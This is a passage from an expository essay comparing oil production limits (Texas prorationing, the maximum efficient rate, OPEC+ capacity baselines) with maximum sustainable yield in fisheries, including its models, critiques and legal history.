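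Even the daily allowable was often not based on engineering. Louisiana published a schedule in 1939 that gave deeper wells a higher allowable, to encourage deep drilling and help cover its cost. New Mexico's 2008 rule also allows more from deeper wells. A well on 40 acres may produce 80 barrels a day if the pool lies less than 5,000 feet down and 635 if it lies below 17,000, before the state applies a percentage for market demand. Depth affects the cost of a well far more than how fast it can safely produce. Officials rely on engineering when they make exceptions. They may set a lower rate for a pool if the standard one would damage the reservoir, and a higher rate only if they know enough about the reservoir to be sure that it won't cause damage.

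### Conservation or a cartel

Critics of prorationing said that conservation was a cover for a cartel run by the states. Kramer comes close to saying the same when remarking that OPEC, the exporting countries' organisation, was not the first to limit oil production to hold the price above its market level. Vafai saw enough parallels to use American prorationing as the model for explaining OPEC's production plans. OPEC also listed conservation among its principles.

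The strongest evidence for this reading is the movement of the Texas figure from eight days to thirty. The choice of wells to exempt also supports it. Texas restricted its strong wells and let the weak ones run, whereas a state that wanted to produce a given amount of oil with the least waste would have run its best wells and closed its worst. The exemptions kept thousands of small owners in business and encouraged them to drill wells that the field did not need. The conservation laws did not count the steel and labour used in those wells as waste.

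People in the industry also argued publicly for the limits. The Interstate Oil Compact Commission's *Oil for Today and for Tomorrow* (1952), a booklet for general readers, contains a chapter called "Excess Oil Production Causes Waste". Its author, H. B. Fell, was an oil operator and vice-president of a national association of independent producers.

Yet the waste was real. In 1931 gas flares lit up the towns of East Texas at night, and under the rule of capture any operator there who slowed down alone would have lost oil to neighbors. A limit based on market demand protects a reservoir whenever that limit is below the MER, whatever the officials who set it intended. Producers may also waste less when the price is steady. In *An Equilibrium Theory of Proration* (1938), the oil economist Joseph Pogue wrote that the physical and economic sides of the system affected each other too much to separate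 cleanly.

The conservation argument is convincing for East Texas in the early 1930s, when some limit was urgent and nobody could yet calculate the right one. It is much weaker for 1962, when wells were allowed to produce only eight days in some months. By then engineers had thirty years of data, and a state concerned only with waste could have set an MER for each sensitive field and left the others unrestricted. The science gave the commission a lawful reason to limit production, but for most of those forty years the commission based the size of the limits on buyers' forecasts.

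In 2020, after the pandemic sharply reduced demand for fuel and storage tanks filled up, two Texas producers, Pioneer Natural Resources and Parsley Energy, asked the commission to bring prorationing back. The law still counted production beyond reasonable market demand as waste, so the commission had the power to do so. Larger companies and trade associations told it to leave the market alone. In May the commissioners dismissed the request by two votes to one. The argument was about prices and storage, so an estimate of how fast each reservoir could safely produce would have been little help to either side.

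### A law that required the maximum efficient rate

At Elk Hills in California, the production limit did not depend on the price of oil, at least on paper. The US Navy had held this field in reserve for decades as fuel for a future war. After the Arab oil embargo, Congress passed the Naval Petroleum Reserves Production Act of 1976, which ordered the government to produce oil from the reserve at the maximum efficient rate for up to six years and let the president extend the period. The act therefore made the MER a target as well as a ceiling, and defined it in much the same words as the offshore rule.

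The law had removed market demand from the definition, but the definition did not specify a number of barrels, and much of the engineering was still open to dispute. Congress called for enough pipeline capacity to carry at least 350,000 barrels a day, but production peaked in 1981 at about 181,000. The people estimating the rate also worked for an owner that was collecting revenue from the field, of which the government held roughly four-fifths and Chevron the rest.

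Some regulators still limit the rate of individual wells. The Government of Saskatchewan's *Allowable Rate of Production* (2024) gives many of the province's wells no fixed number. Their operators must follow "good production practice", which means that they may pump as fast as they like unless this significantly reduces ultimate recovery or other owners' chance of getting their share. Other wells get a default limit that rises with depth. Their operators can apply for a different one, which for a vertical well comes from a formula:

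maximum rate = 0.5 × area × thickness × porosity × oil content × shrinkage

The terms are scaled measures of the oil-bearing rock beneath the tract. Porosity is the share of the rock that is open space, oil content accounts for the water in that space, and shrinkage is the volume the oil loses on its way to the surface. For a 40-acre tract with six metres of oil-bearing rock, 15 percent porosity and standard values for the other terms, the limit is about 4.6 cubic metres a day, or 29 barrels.

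The product of those terms estimates how much oil lies under the tract, which is the basis that Rowan & Nichols wanted for East Texas. The formula leaves out pressure and what drives the oil, so it is better suited to sharing a pool fairly than to finding the rate at which the pool starts to lose oil. A separate penalty does more to protect the reservoir, because it discourages operators from using up the gas that pushes the oil out. If a well brings up more than 177 cubic metres of gas with each cubic metre of oil, the province cuts the well's oil limit in proportion, so a well with twice that much gas per cubic metre of oil may produce half as much oil.

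### OPEC+ hires the engineers

OPEC+, the alliance of OPEC with Russia and other exporters, has tried to base its quotas on outside engineering assessments. Members had long argued over the production baselines used to calculate their quotas, and Angola left OPEC over its target. In November 2025 ministers agreed that from 2027 each country's baseline would be its *maximum sustainable capacity*. Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) defines this as the average daily output that a country can reach within 90 days and then sustain for a year, including planned maintenance.

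Capacity measures how much a country's wells, pipelines and terminals can deliver over one year, whereas an MER, which sounds similar, protects the oil recovered over a reservoir's whole life. A rate that damages reservoirs would still count in full as capacity if a country could sustain it for a year. Ministers choose the group's total production with the market in mind and use capacity only to divide it, much as the Texas commission used hourly potential.

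Countries therefore have a strong interest in a high assessment. The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, presented this as a virtue because the system rewards those who invest in production, but it also rewards those who argue well for a higher figure. If ministers set every quota at 80 percent of capacity, a country assessed at 5.2 million barrels a day could sell 240,000 barrels a day more than it could with an assessment of 4.9 million. At the late-November 2026 price of about $91 a barrel, the extra sales would be worth roughly $8 billion a year.

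The group hired the American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton to assess most members. *OPEC+ keeps output increase on hold, approves new quota system* (2025), on the firm's own site, explains that sanctions required other arrangements for Russia, Venezuela and Iran. A non-American firm was to assess Russia and Venezuela. For Iran, the group would use average production from August to October 2026. Iran was at war with the United States during those months, and the war also disrupted exports from its neighbours. The analyst Jorge Leon, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (2026), observed that every country with a shortfall could plausibly call it temporary.

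OPEC's secretary-general, Haitham Al Ghais, said in mid-November 2026 that an "independent and objective process" had established members' capacities for the first time. Within two weeks the plan had stalled. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026) reported in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* that the assessors had put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day and that Iraq considered this too low. Kazakhstan also disputed its figure. Other press reports put Iraq's assessment at 5 million and its claim at 5.2 million, so the gap was only about 4 to 6 percent. But Iraq had warned that it might leave if its quota did not rise, and the United Arab Emirates had already left in May.

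On 29 November the ministers postponed the decision. Leon, quoted in Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026), called the outcome "a decision not to decide". Countries with objections have until the end of March 2027 to finish their talks with the consultants, and the group is to settle the baselines on 6 June, or earlier if the market allows. Existing targets stay in place for the first quarter of 2027.

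Iraq's oil ministry afterwards denied any plan to leave and any quarrel with Saudi Arabia. It described its position on capacity as a purely technical matter, as Lee reports in *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (2026). But two days before the meeting, the oil minister had told reporters that Iraq was "negotiating with OPEC to raise Iraq's production ceiling", according to the Associated Press in *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026).

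## What maximum sustainable yield is and how it is calculated

Unlike oil, fish replace themselves, so a fleet could land a catch of some size every year indefinitely. The largest such catch is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY). In the simplest model, biologists calculate it from how fast a stock can grow and how large it would become if nobody fished it. Both are hard to measure, because the fish are out of sight and many fleets were fishing long before anyone kept records.

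### Where the surplus comes from

In 1931 the British biologist E. S. Russell described changes in the weight of a fish stock as a balance of gains and losses. Over a year the stock gains weight as young fish reach catchable size and older ones grow, and loses weight to natural deaths and fishing. If the gains exceed the losses from natural deaths, the difference is a surplus, and a fleet that catches exactly that amount leaves the stock the same size.

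Russell's accounts did not show how the surplus depends on the size of the stock. *Maximum Sustainable Yield* (Tsikliras and Froese, 2019) credits the next step to the Norwegian biologist Johan Hjort, whose group applied an S-shaped curve of population growth to whales in 1933. A population that follows this curve grows fastest at about half its final size. In Britain, Michael Graham applied the same curve to fish in 1935 and argued that a fleet would eventually catch just as much if it fished less.

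The usual formula comes from Schaefer (1954), in *Some aspects of the dynamics of populations important to the management*, of commercial fisheries. Schaefer worked on Pacific tuna, whose age nobody could then determine, and so needed a method that ignored age. Let *B* be the stock's *biomass*, the total weight of its fish. Let *K* be the biomass it would reach without fishing, and *r* its yearly growth rate when there are few fish and plenty of food. Then

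yearly surplus = *rB*(1 − *B*/*K*)

A very small stock has little surplus because it has few parents. A stock close to *K* also has little, because crowding slows its growth until births only just make up for deaths. Between these extremes the surplus follows a symmetrical arch. Its slope is *r* − 2*rB*/*K*, which is zero at the top, where *B* = *K*/2. Putting that biomass back into the formula gives

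MSY = *r* × *K*/2 × 1/2 = *rK*/4

The *fishing mortality rate*, *F*, is the rate at which fishing removes fish from the stock. Here it is treated as the share of the biomass caught in a year. The stock holds steady when the catch, *FB*, equals the surplus, which happens when *F* = *r*(1 − *B*/*K*). At half the unfished biomass, this gives *F*<sub>MSY</sub> = *r*/2.

*A Management Model for the Central Stock of the Northern Anchovy* (Radovich and MacCall, 1979) fitted the curve to surveys of eggs and larvae off California from 1951 to 1975. It estimated *r* at 0.36 and *K* at 4 million short tons, so the largest surplus was 360,000 tons a year, from a stock of 2 million tons.

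In *Fishery Dynamics and Present Status of the Yellowfin Tuna Population*, Schaefer (1967) acknowledged that the formula treats a tonne of young fish as equivalent to a tonne of old ones, which "cannot be strictly true", and assumes that the stock responds to fishing at once, although the effect on the number of young may take years to appear. Schaefer thought yellowfin tuna met the assumptions well enough, and concluded that the fleet was already somewhat overfishing the tuna.

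### A fixed catch and a fixed share

Suppose a stock has an *r* of 0.4 and a *K* of 1,000,000 tonnes. Its MSY is 0.4 × 1,000,000 / 4 = 100,000 tonnes a year, taken from a stock of 500,000 tonnes, so *F*<sub>MSY</sub> is 20 percent.

Suppose a few bad years have left the stock at 450,000 tonnes. Its surplus is 0.4 × 450,000 × 0.55 = 99,000 tonnes. If the government keeps the quota at 100,000 tonnes, the stock loses 1,000 tonnes in the first year. The smaller stock then produces a smaller surplus, so the loss grows each year. If the fleet instead takes 20 percent of the stock, it catches 90,000 tonnes in the first year and the stock grows by 9,000 tonnes.

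| Year | Stock if the fleet takes 100,000 tonnes a year | Stock if the fleet takes 20 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450,000 | 450,000 |
| 10 | 438,000 | 494,000 |
| 20 | 418,000 | 499,000 |
| 30 | 380,000 | 500,000 |
| 40 | 282,000 | 500,000 |
| 48 | 0 | 500,000 |

The fixed quota destroys the stock even though it equals the correct MSY. For the first twenty years the decline is so slow that surveys might well miss it.

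The problem gets worse if the scientists are wrong about the stock. If they believe that *r* is 0.5, they calculate an MSY of 125,000 tonnes, which is more than this stock can produce at any size. A fixed quota of 125,000 tonnes wipes out even a stock that starts at the ideal 500,000 tonnes within twelve years. If they use the same mistaken *r* to set a fishing rate, they choose 25 percent instead of 20. The stock then shrinks to 375,000 tonnes, where its surplus equals a quarter of its biomass, and goes on yielding 93,750 tonnes a year.

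So the same 25 percent error destroys the fishery under a fixed quota and reduces its catch by about 6 percent under a fixed share. A fixed share corrects itself, because the catch falls along with the stock. Under this rule, an error in *r* alone would wipe out the stock only if scientists overestimated *r* at least twofold, because the fleet would then be taking 40 percent a year, the fastest this stock can grow. The form of the rule can therefore matter more than the accuracy of the estimate of *r*. But unlike a fixed quota, a fixed share requires someone to estimate the size of the stock every year to work out how much 20 percent is.

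### Other models of the same fish

In 1957, the British biologists Ray Beverton and Sidney Holt instead modelled a single generation of fish from the age at which nets first catch them. As the generation ages, each survivor weighs more but fewer survive. A fleet that catches the fish too young therefore loses growth, and one that waits too long loses fish to natural deaths. The model gives the best catch per young fish entering the fishery. As Schaefer stressed, this is the same as the best total catch only if the number of young stays constant however few parents are left.

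Beverton and Holt also proposed a curve for that relationship, in which more parents always produce more young, but with diminishing returns. The Canadian biologist William Ricker instead proposed a dome-shaped curve, in which extra parents beyond a certain point reduce the number of surviving young, for instance by eating them. When Schaefer combined the two kinds of model for yellowfin tuna, the relationship he inferred looked much like Ricker's dome.

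In these models, a stock can have more than one MSY. According to *MSY needs no epitaph* (Pauly and Froese, 2020), Holt often pointed out that the figure depends on the size at which the gear starts to catch fish. Switching to a wider mesh may therefore change the MSY even if the fish don't change, much as drilling more wells can raise an oil reservoir's MER. Ricker's widely used 1975 definition ties the MSY to "existing environmental conditions", and he added that for stocks with irregular breeding this may mean catching less in some years.

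Even in models that don't use ages, the shape of the curve is disputed. In W. W. Fox's 1970 version, the surplus peaks at 37 percent of *K* instead of 50, so a stock at 40 percent of its unfished size is overfished on Schaefer's curve but in good condition on Fox's. Pella and Tomlinson had already added a third parameter in 1969 that lets the peak fall anywhere. Pauly and Froese complain that neither alternative has a convincing biological basis, and that a manager can choose a shape that makes a stock look healthier. But they prefer Schaefer's symmetrical curve partly because it is simple, and Schaefer accepted that some organisms would need a more complicated one.

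### Learning the numbers by overfishing

A government would like to know the MSY before the fleet reaches it. Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters argued in *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (Science, 1993) that this is statistically impossible, and that nobody can achieve sustainable exploitation "without first overexploiting the resource".

Suppose a young fishery catches 19,000 tonnes a year, and the stock settles at 95 percent of its unfished size. Biologists estimate the decline from the drop in each boat's daily catch since fishing began. If they can measure it only to within 2 percentage points, the stock could have fallen by anywhere from 3 to 7 percent. On Schaefer's curve, a 3 percent fall implies an MSY of about 163,000 tonnes, and a 7 percent fall implies about 73,000. If the fleet instead catches 100,000 tonnes a year from a stock at half its unfished size, the same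 measurement error changes the MSY estimate by less than 1 percent.

Even then, the biologists have assumed that the curve follows Schaefer's model. To confirm that the catch peaks at that point, they need data from beyond the peak, where more fishing brings in a smaller catch, and by the time they have those data the fleet is too big.

Data from the near side are often missing too, because most fisheries began before the research did. Schaefer conceded that the 1954 examples had little or no information from the years well before the largest catches, and without it *K* is partly a guess. *Mortality drives production dynamics of Atlantic cod through 1100 years of fishing* raises the possibility of reconstructing past stocks from ear bones found in archaeological digs, but few species are likely to have left such a record.

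Ludwig and colleagues added that scientists cannot run controlled experiments on a whole sea, so they go on disagreeing even after a collapse. The Peruvian anchoveta catch dropped from 10 million tonnes to almost nothing in a few years, and two decades later scientists still disagreed about how much of the drop was due to fishing and how much to El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. They also described a ratchet effect, in which owners buy more boats in good years and ask the government for help to keep them in bad years, so fishing increases but does not fall back. They advised acting before scientists agree and preferring reversible measures.

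The claim that people inevitably overexploit resources is too strong. The article that makes it also describes Pacific salmon as a partial exception, with record catches in Alaska after managers let more fish spawn, though ocean conditions had also been favourable. The statistical argument is harder to dismiss, and it applies to any limit whose value depends on where damage begins.

### One number for many stocks

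By the 1970s biologists had many complaints about MSY. Environment Hawai'i's *Challenging the Dogma of MSY* (2012), a review of a history by Carmel Finley, repeats a joke attributed to the British fishery scientist John Gulland that biologists had shown MSY did not exist, economists had shown it would be misleading if it did, and it was the key to modern fisheries management. In *Scientific Advice on Catch Levels*, Gulland and Boerema accepted that MSY had supplied target catches on "an objective scientific basis", but found it an inadequate guide where the biology was complex.

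The best-known attack on MSY is the Canadian biologist Peter Larkin's 1977 paper, *An epitaph for the concept of maximum sustained yield*. In a mock epitaph in verse, he wrote that MSY set yields too high and did not specify how to divide them. He also argued that what is managed as one stock is often several. In Ludwig and colleagues' summary of his argument, scientists could not control how, where or how much fleets fished, and this had eliminated some local stocks of herring, cod, salmon and other fish.

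Suppose that the stock in the worked example is really two stocks of 500,000 tonnes each when unfished, one with an *r* of 0.6 and the other with an *r* of 0.2. Their MSYs are 75,000 and 25,000 tonnes, which still add up to 100,000. But a fleet that takes 20 percent of both removes the slower stock as fast as it can grow, so that stock shrinks towards zero. The faster one settles at about 333,000 tonnes and yields 67,000. Pauly and Froese describe a real case in which managers calculated a single MSY for orange roughy by adding up populations that live on different undersea mountains and do not mix. Several of those populations collapsed.

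Species also eat each other. Cod in the Baltic eat sprat, so a fleet that takes the full MSY of sprat cannot expect to get the full MSY of cod too. Even Pauly and Froese, who defend MSY, accept that fisheries can't achieve the separate MSYs of several species at once. They would keep small prey fish above 60 percent of their unfished biomass to leave enough for seabirds, whales and larger fish.

The values of *r* and *K* also change. If warmer water cuts the *r* of the example stock from 0.4 to 0.3, its MSY drops to 75,000 tonnes, and a quota of 100,000 tonnes, once correct, will now destroy the stock. *Abrupt declines in fish productivity often precede stock collapses in marine fisheries* tracked the surplus of assessed stocks over time, calculating each year's surplus as the catch plus the change in biomass. As its title states, sudden drops often came before collapses.

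Tsikliras and Froese consider the complaint that maximum sustainable yield ignores the environment and other species overstated, because *r* already includes the effects of predators, food and egg survival. That is a fair answer when a stock's surroundings vary around a stable average, but not when the average changes. In that case, Pauly and Froese recommend splitting the data into reasonably stable periods and assessing each separately.

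### The economists' lower optimum

In his 1954 article on open access, Gordon also objected to maximum sustainable yield as a goal. The catch hardly changes near its maximum, while the cost of fishing keeps rising with every extra boat, so the last part of the catch costs more than it is worth.

Suppose fish in the worked example sell for $1,000 a tonne, and each percentage point of *F* costs the fleet $2 million a year. At *F*<sub>MSY</sub>, the fleet earns $100 million and spends $40 million, for a profit of $60 million. If it takes 16 percent of the stock instead of 20, it lands 96,000 tonnes, spends $32 million and makes a profit of $64 million. The stock also settles at 600,000 tonnes instead of 500,000. Under open access, the profit falls to zero when the fleet takes 32 percent of the stock. The catch is then only 64,000 tonnes, from a stock of 200,000.

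The economic objection is therefore an argument for leaving more fish in the sea, at least when owners value future income as much as present income. Discounting future income, as McDonald wanted to do for oil, favours leaving fewer. As with oil, the most profitable rate also changes with prices.

### A limit instead of a target

Defenders of MSY now mostly answer these objections by proposing a different use for it. Pauly and Froese argue that it should be an upper limit that fleets stay below, because a manager who aims for exactly the MSY stock size, and succeeds, will still find the stock below it about half the time. They once thought the concept too simplistic, but changed their minds after newer statistical methods let them fit Schaefer's model to hundreds of stocks.

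Holt partly agreed with them. Current Affairs' *'Sustainable Fishing' is a Lie*, a hostile opinion piece, quotes his earlier verdict that MSY "enthrones and institutionalizes greed". Near the end of his life, Holt and Froese wrote to the European Commission to propose fishing at around 60 percent of *F*<sub>MSY</sub>, which they expected to yield 95 percent of the maximum catch.

Later simulations of four European stocks, reported in *The ICES MSY approach to reference point estimation is not precautionary* (Winker, Cardinale and colleagues, 2025), support that estimate. ICES, the international council that gives scientific advice on fishing in the Northeast Atlantic, wants no more than a 5 percent chance that fishing at *F*<sub>MSY</sub> will push a stock below the size at which its breeding suffers. When the simulations included assessment errors and the delay between collecting data and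 setting the catch, the risk exceeded 5 percent for three of the four stocks. Fishing at about 60 percent of *F*<sub>MSY</sub> would have reduced the long-term catch by less than 5 percent.

The loss is larger on Schaefer's curve, where fishing at 60 percent of *F*<sub>MSY</sub> reduces the catch by 16 percent. The models that Winker and colleagues used track the ages of the fish, and for these stocks they produce a curve with a flatter top. On either curve, fishing slightly below *F*<sub>MSY</sub> reduces the catch only a little, while fishing above it puts the stock at risk. In the worked example, cutting the fishing rate by a fifth reduces the catch by only 4 percent.

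When MSY is treated as a limit, managers must still choose how far below it to stay, which depends on how much risk they will accept. Treating it as a limit also doesn't satisfy people who reject the aim itself. Current Affairs objects that a policy of removing half the fish in the sea and calling the result sustainable treats wild animals as a crop. A better estimate of *r* would not resolve this dispute, because it is about values.

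### Errors in counting the fish

Fishing at a chosen rate requires an estimate of how many fish there are. *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, Science, 2024) checked such estimates for 230 stocks. A new assessment recalculates the size of the stock in earlier years as well as the current one, so the paper compared 756 estimates that managers had received at the time with the latest assessment's figures for the same years.

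The older assessments overestimated the size of 152 of the 230 stocks. On average, their estimates of stock size as a share of the largest past size were 11.5 percent too high. About 17 percent of the estimates were more than one and a half times the later figure, and 8.5 percent were more than double.

The bias was worst for overfished stocks, where it produced what Edgar and colleagues call *phantom recoveries*. An assessment would show a low stock beginning to rise, then later assessments would erase that rise and show a new one starting a few years later. A manager who believed in each recovery would keep allowing catches that prevented a real one. After correcting for the bias, Edgar and colleagues estimated that 24 of the stocks had collapsed, or fallen below a tenth of their largest size, compared with 13 in current assessments.

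In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary in the same issue, Froese and Pauly (2024) blamed models that overestimate how productive a depleted stock is. These models can have more than 40 parameters, and modellers often have to fill in unknown ones with values that worked before. Froese and Pauly suggested returning to simpler models, which they had long favoured.

Steven Cadrin, a marine scientist with decades of experience in stock assessment, called the study's findings "invalid" in West Hawaii Today's *Counting all the fish in the sea may be even trickier* (2024), partly because the latest assessments may be just as wrong as the older ones. Ray Hilborn said that many managers already look back at past errors and correct for them. But Boris Worm, a professor of marine conservation, thought the study was groundbreaking because it revealed a bias towards optimism.

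Cadrin's point is strongest against the results for overfished stocks. Edgar and colleagues used the latest assessments both to decide which stocks were overfished and to judge the older estimates. If a stock's latest assessment is too low by chance, the stock is more likely to count as overfished, and its older estimates will look too high. The same effect would make older estimates for healthy stocks look too low, and Edgar and colleagues found both patterns. They got similar results when they sorted the stocks by their condition five years earlier, which removes some of the doubt. The 11.5 percent average is the safer finding because it does not depend on the sorting, although it still relies on the latest assessments being closer to the truth than the older estimates.

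An average error of that size would do little harm in the worked example. If scientists always overestimate the stock by 11.5 percent, a fleet that is supposed to take 20 percent takes about 22 percent. The stock settles at around 442,000 tonnes, and the catch is about 1 percent below the maximum. But if they always report twice as many fish as there are, the fleet takes 40 percent a year and the stock dwindles away, even under the rule that let it survive when *r* was wrong. With the same error, a fleet that aimed for 16 percent would take 32 percent, and the stock would survive at 200,000 tonnes.

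Errors that large happen even where the data are good. Hilborn (2023), in *Ray Hilborn presentation*, told a US fishery council that the Pacific halibut commission had perhaps the best data in the world, yet twice in 35 years its staff had recognised that their assessments were far off, perhaps by a factor of two. He was testifying for a sport-fishing association about a plan to rebuild a different stock.

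## How maximum sustainable yield became law and how quotas departed from it

The US State Department made maximum sustainable yield the goal of American fishing policy in January 1949, five years before Schaefer published the formula for calculating it. The historians Carmel Finley and Naomi Oreskes went through State Department and United Nations archives to find out why. In *Maximum sustained yield: a policy disguised as science* (2013), they concluded that the department had used the concept as a political tool.

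### The State Department's interest in fish

In 1936 Japan proposed a scientific survey of the sockeye salmon in Bristol Bay, Alaska, then the richest fishery in the world. American fishermen objected, and Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied that they had given up part of their harvest to conserve the salmon, which would be pointless if the Japanese started fishing there too. Japan withdrew the proposal. Oreskes and Finley (2007), in *A Historical Analysis of the Collapse of Pacific Groundfish*, write that there was already considerable evidence that Americans were overfishing the bay. They argue that Hull's political reply turned into a scientific claim that the United States managed its fisheries for conservation.

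The United States had the opposite interest in tuna, because its boats fished for it off other countries' coasts. In 1945 President Truman proclaimed an American right to create conservation zones off the country's own coasts. The government created none, but Latin American countries cited the proclamation when they extended their jurisdiction over waters where American tuna boats worked. The United States now wanted a principle that would keep Japanese boats away from Alaskan salmon but let American boats keep catching tuna off Latin America.

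Wilbert Chapman, the State Department's first fisheries attaché, based the 1949 policy on maximum sustainable yield. He published a bell-shaped curve on which the catch rises with the amount of fishing, peaks and then falls. Pauly and Froese point out that the curve suited both disputes well. Supposedly, the tuna off Central and South America were on the left of the peak, where fishing was "inadequate" and more boats would be welcome, and Alaskan salmon were on the right, where it was "excessive". Chapman cited no scientific papers to support any of these claims.

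The department also feared that if countries could restrict fishing boats off their coasts, they might restrict warships next. In 1953 the UN's International Law Commission proposed binding international rules on high-seas fishing, under the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and a territorial sea of six miles instead of three. A year later Venezuela proposed a 200-mile limit at a conference in Caracas. American diplomats prevented a vote on it, but the meeting called for a conference on the living resources of the sea. The Americans then had that conference moved to the United Nations and to Europe, where fewer Latin Americans would attend, and took control of its agenda.

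Delegates to an international conference in Rome in 1955 made maximum sustainable yield the objective of fisheries management and agreed that conservation measures should apply when scientific evidence showed that fishing was harming a stock or was likely to. As a result, Oreskes writes in *A Historical Analysis of U.S. Fisheries Science, Development and Management, 1945-1995*, a country that wanted to exclude foreign boats first had to prove that its fish were overexploited. Finley adds that wealthy nations could therefore fish unhindered off the coasts of poorer ones until the 1970s.

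The Rome agreement was a set of recommendations that went to the International Law Commission, though Oreskes calls it a treaty. The 1958 Geneva convention on high-seas fishing put something similar into law. It let a coastal state impose conservation measures on its own only if they were urgent, rested on appropriate scientific findings and did not discriminate against foreign boats.

### The biology is older than the diplomacy

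Biologists had been working towards MSY since the 1930s, when Hjort and Graham applied the S-shaped growth curve to whales and fish. Pauly and Froese accept nearly all of the political history. They call Chapman's version an abuse and a fake, because nothing in biology implies a bell-shaped curve, but they say Schaefer corrected it in 1954 with a formula based on ecology dating from the nineteenth century. Oreskes's claim that "there is no scientific basis for MSY" is therefore too strong. The theory existed by the time the delegates reached Rome, although biologists lacked the data to apply it to most stocks.

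Some British and Japanese delegates at Rome still objected that the assumptions behind maximum sustainable yield were too optimistic, too simple and unsupported by data, as Martin (2012) notes in a review of Finley's book. Martin would have liked the book to say more about where these objectors came from, since Britain and Japan had fishing interests too. If American interests are a reason to distrust American science, British and Japanese interests are also a reason to distrust the objections.

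The strongest point in this exchange is the one about the burden of proof, because it doesn't depend on whether the curve was right. Ludwig and colleagues later argued that nobody can locate the peak of the curve until a fleet has gone past it. A country that has to prove overfishing before it can restrict boats must therefore usually allow some overfishing first, even if its biological theory is perfect. The Rome wording covered harm that was only likely, but somebody still had to show that it was likely. By then, the fleet is also hard to shrink. Finley (2011) observes in *All the Fish in the Sea* that once a country has built enough boats to catch the maximum yield, the political pressure to keep them all working is almost impossible to resist.

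### Into treaties and statutes

The 1949 policy was meant to protect open seas, but it lost that purpose in the 1970s, when coastal states claimed 200 miles of sea after all. The United States made its own claim in the Fishery Conservation and Management Act of 1976. Maximum sustainable yield remained in use, and coastal states now applied it to waters from which they could exclude foreigners.

Under Article 61 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), each coastal state sets the allowable catch in its 200-mile zone. It must aim to maintain or restore stocks at levels that can produce the maximum sustainable yield, "as qualified by relevant environmental and economic factors", including the needs of fishing communities. Another article exempts the state's decision on the allowable catch from the convention's compulsory dispute procedure. A government can therefore cite the needs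 of its ports to justify a high catch, and no foreign government can challenge the number before a binding tribunal.

The American act of 1976 left a similar gap. It told regional councils, on which the fishing industry was well represented, to aim for an "optimum" yield, defined as the maximum sustainable yield "as modified" by economic, social or ecological factors. This allowed a council to set its target above the maximum sustainable yield. In 1996 Congress changed "modified" to "reduced", so that these factors could only lower the target. It also required councils to rebuild overfished stocks, within ten years where the biology allowed. Amendments in 2006 required an annual catch limit for nearly every federally managed stock and forbade councils to set it above what their scientific committees recommended.

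The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 covers stocks that cross the boundaries of national zones or migrate across oceans. It sets *F*<sub>MSY</sub>, the fishing rate that produces the maximum sustainable yield, as a minimum standard for a limit, so managers should hold fishing below that rate. Chapman had thought of the maximum as something to fish up to.

These laws also changed the meaning of overfishing. *Reconsidering Historical Definitions of Overfishing* (Goethel, Cadrin and Rothschild, 2012) reports that people had understood overexploitation since the 1600s to mean catches that could not last. Once management bodies adopted maximum sustainable yield in the 1950s, a stock could count as overfished even if the fleet could keep fishing it at the same rate forever, because it was yielding less than it could. The legal standard is therefore stricter than the stock's survival requires, and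 an industry can argue that breaking it does no lasting harm.

The European Union was late to adopt the goal. Its 2002 fisheries policy aimed to keep stocks just within safe biological limits, according to Mundus Maris, an ocean conservation group. In the same year, governments at the World Summit on Sustainable Development pledged to restore stocks to levels that could produce the maximum sustainable yield, where possible by 2015. Kell and Fromentin (2006), in *The Illusion of MSY*, expected that pledge to drive European policy. The EU reformed its policy in 2013 to require fishing at or below *F*<sub>MSY</sub> by 2015 where possible, and by 2020 at the latest for every stock. When the 2020 deadline passed, fleets were still overfishing a substantial minority of European stocks.

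Some lawyers doubt that maximum sustainable yield belonged in these texts. *The persistence of a concept* (2012), an essay in a law-of-the-sea journal, argues that the concept led governments to regulate the amount of fish landed when they should have regulated the amount of fishing. That criticism applies most to the high seas, where new boats could keep arriving.

### Whales, cod and European ministers

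Whalers had a scientific limit written into their treaty before fishers did, and they exceeded it by more. The 1946 whaling convention required the International Whaling Commission to base its rules on scientific findings, but also to consider the interests of the whaling industry and consumers of whale products. The commission's Antarctic quota began at 16,000 *blue whale units*. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, based roughly on how much oil each gives. The unit was useful for dividing up an oil market, but it did not protect scarce species, because a fleet could fill the quota with any mixture of whales.

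In 1960 the commission asked a small committee of population scientists, soon including Sidney Holt, to work out how large a catch the whales could sustain, and promised to bring the quota into line with the findings by July 1964. The committee correctly predicted that the fleets would not fill their quota of 10,000 units in the 1963–64 season. It advised 4,000 units for the next season, then 3,000 and 2,000 in the two seasons after that. The commission couldn't agree on any figure, so the whaling countries settled on 8,000 among themselves. They caught only about 7,000 because too few whales were left. Any member could also escape a quota by lodging an objection within 90 days.

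Northern cod, the stock off Newfoundland and Labrador, collapsed after two failures. Canada took control of most of the fishing ground in 1977 and aimed to take about a fifth of the stock each year, a cautious target for the time. But its scientists overestimated the number of cod, partly because trawlers could still find dense shoals and their catch rates stayed high. By 1989 the scientists had realised that the fleet was taking at least twice the intended share. The *total allowable catch* (TAC), the legal ceiling on the catch from a stock in a year, was 266,000 tonnes in 1988. Keeping to the target would have meant cutting it to 125,000 tonnes in 1989, but the fisheries minister, Tom Siddon, set it at 235,000.

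The government closed the fishery in July 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their work. Ministers had mostly followed the scientific advice for a decade while it was wrong, then departed from it just as it improved. It is unclear how much the lower figure would have helped in 1989, since most of the damage probably came earlier and the water was unusually cold. Canada did not reopen the commercial fishery until 2024, with a TAC of 18,000 tonnes.

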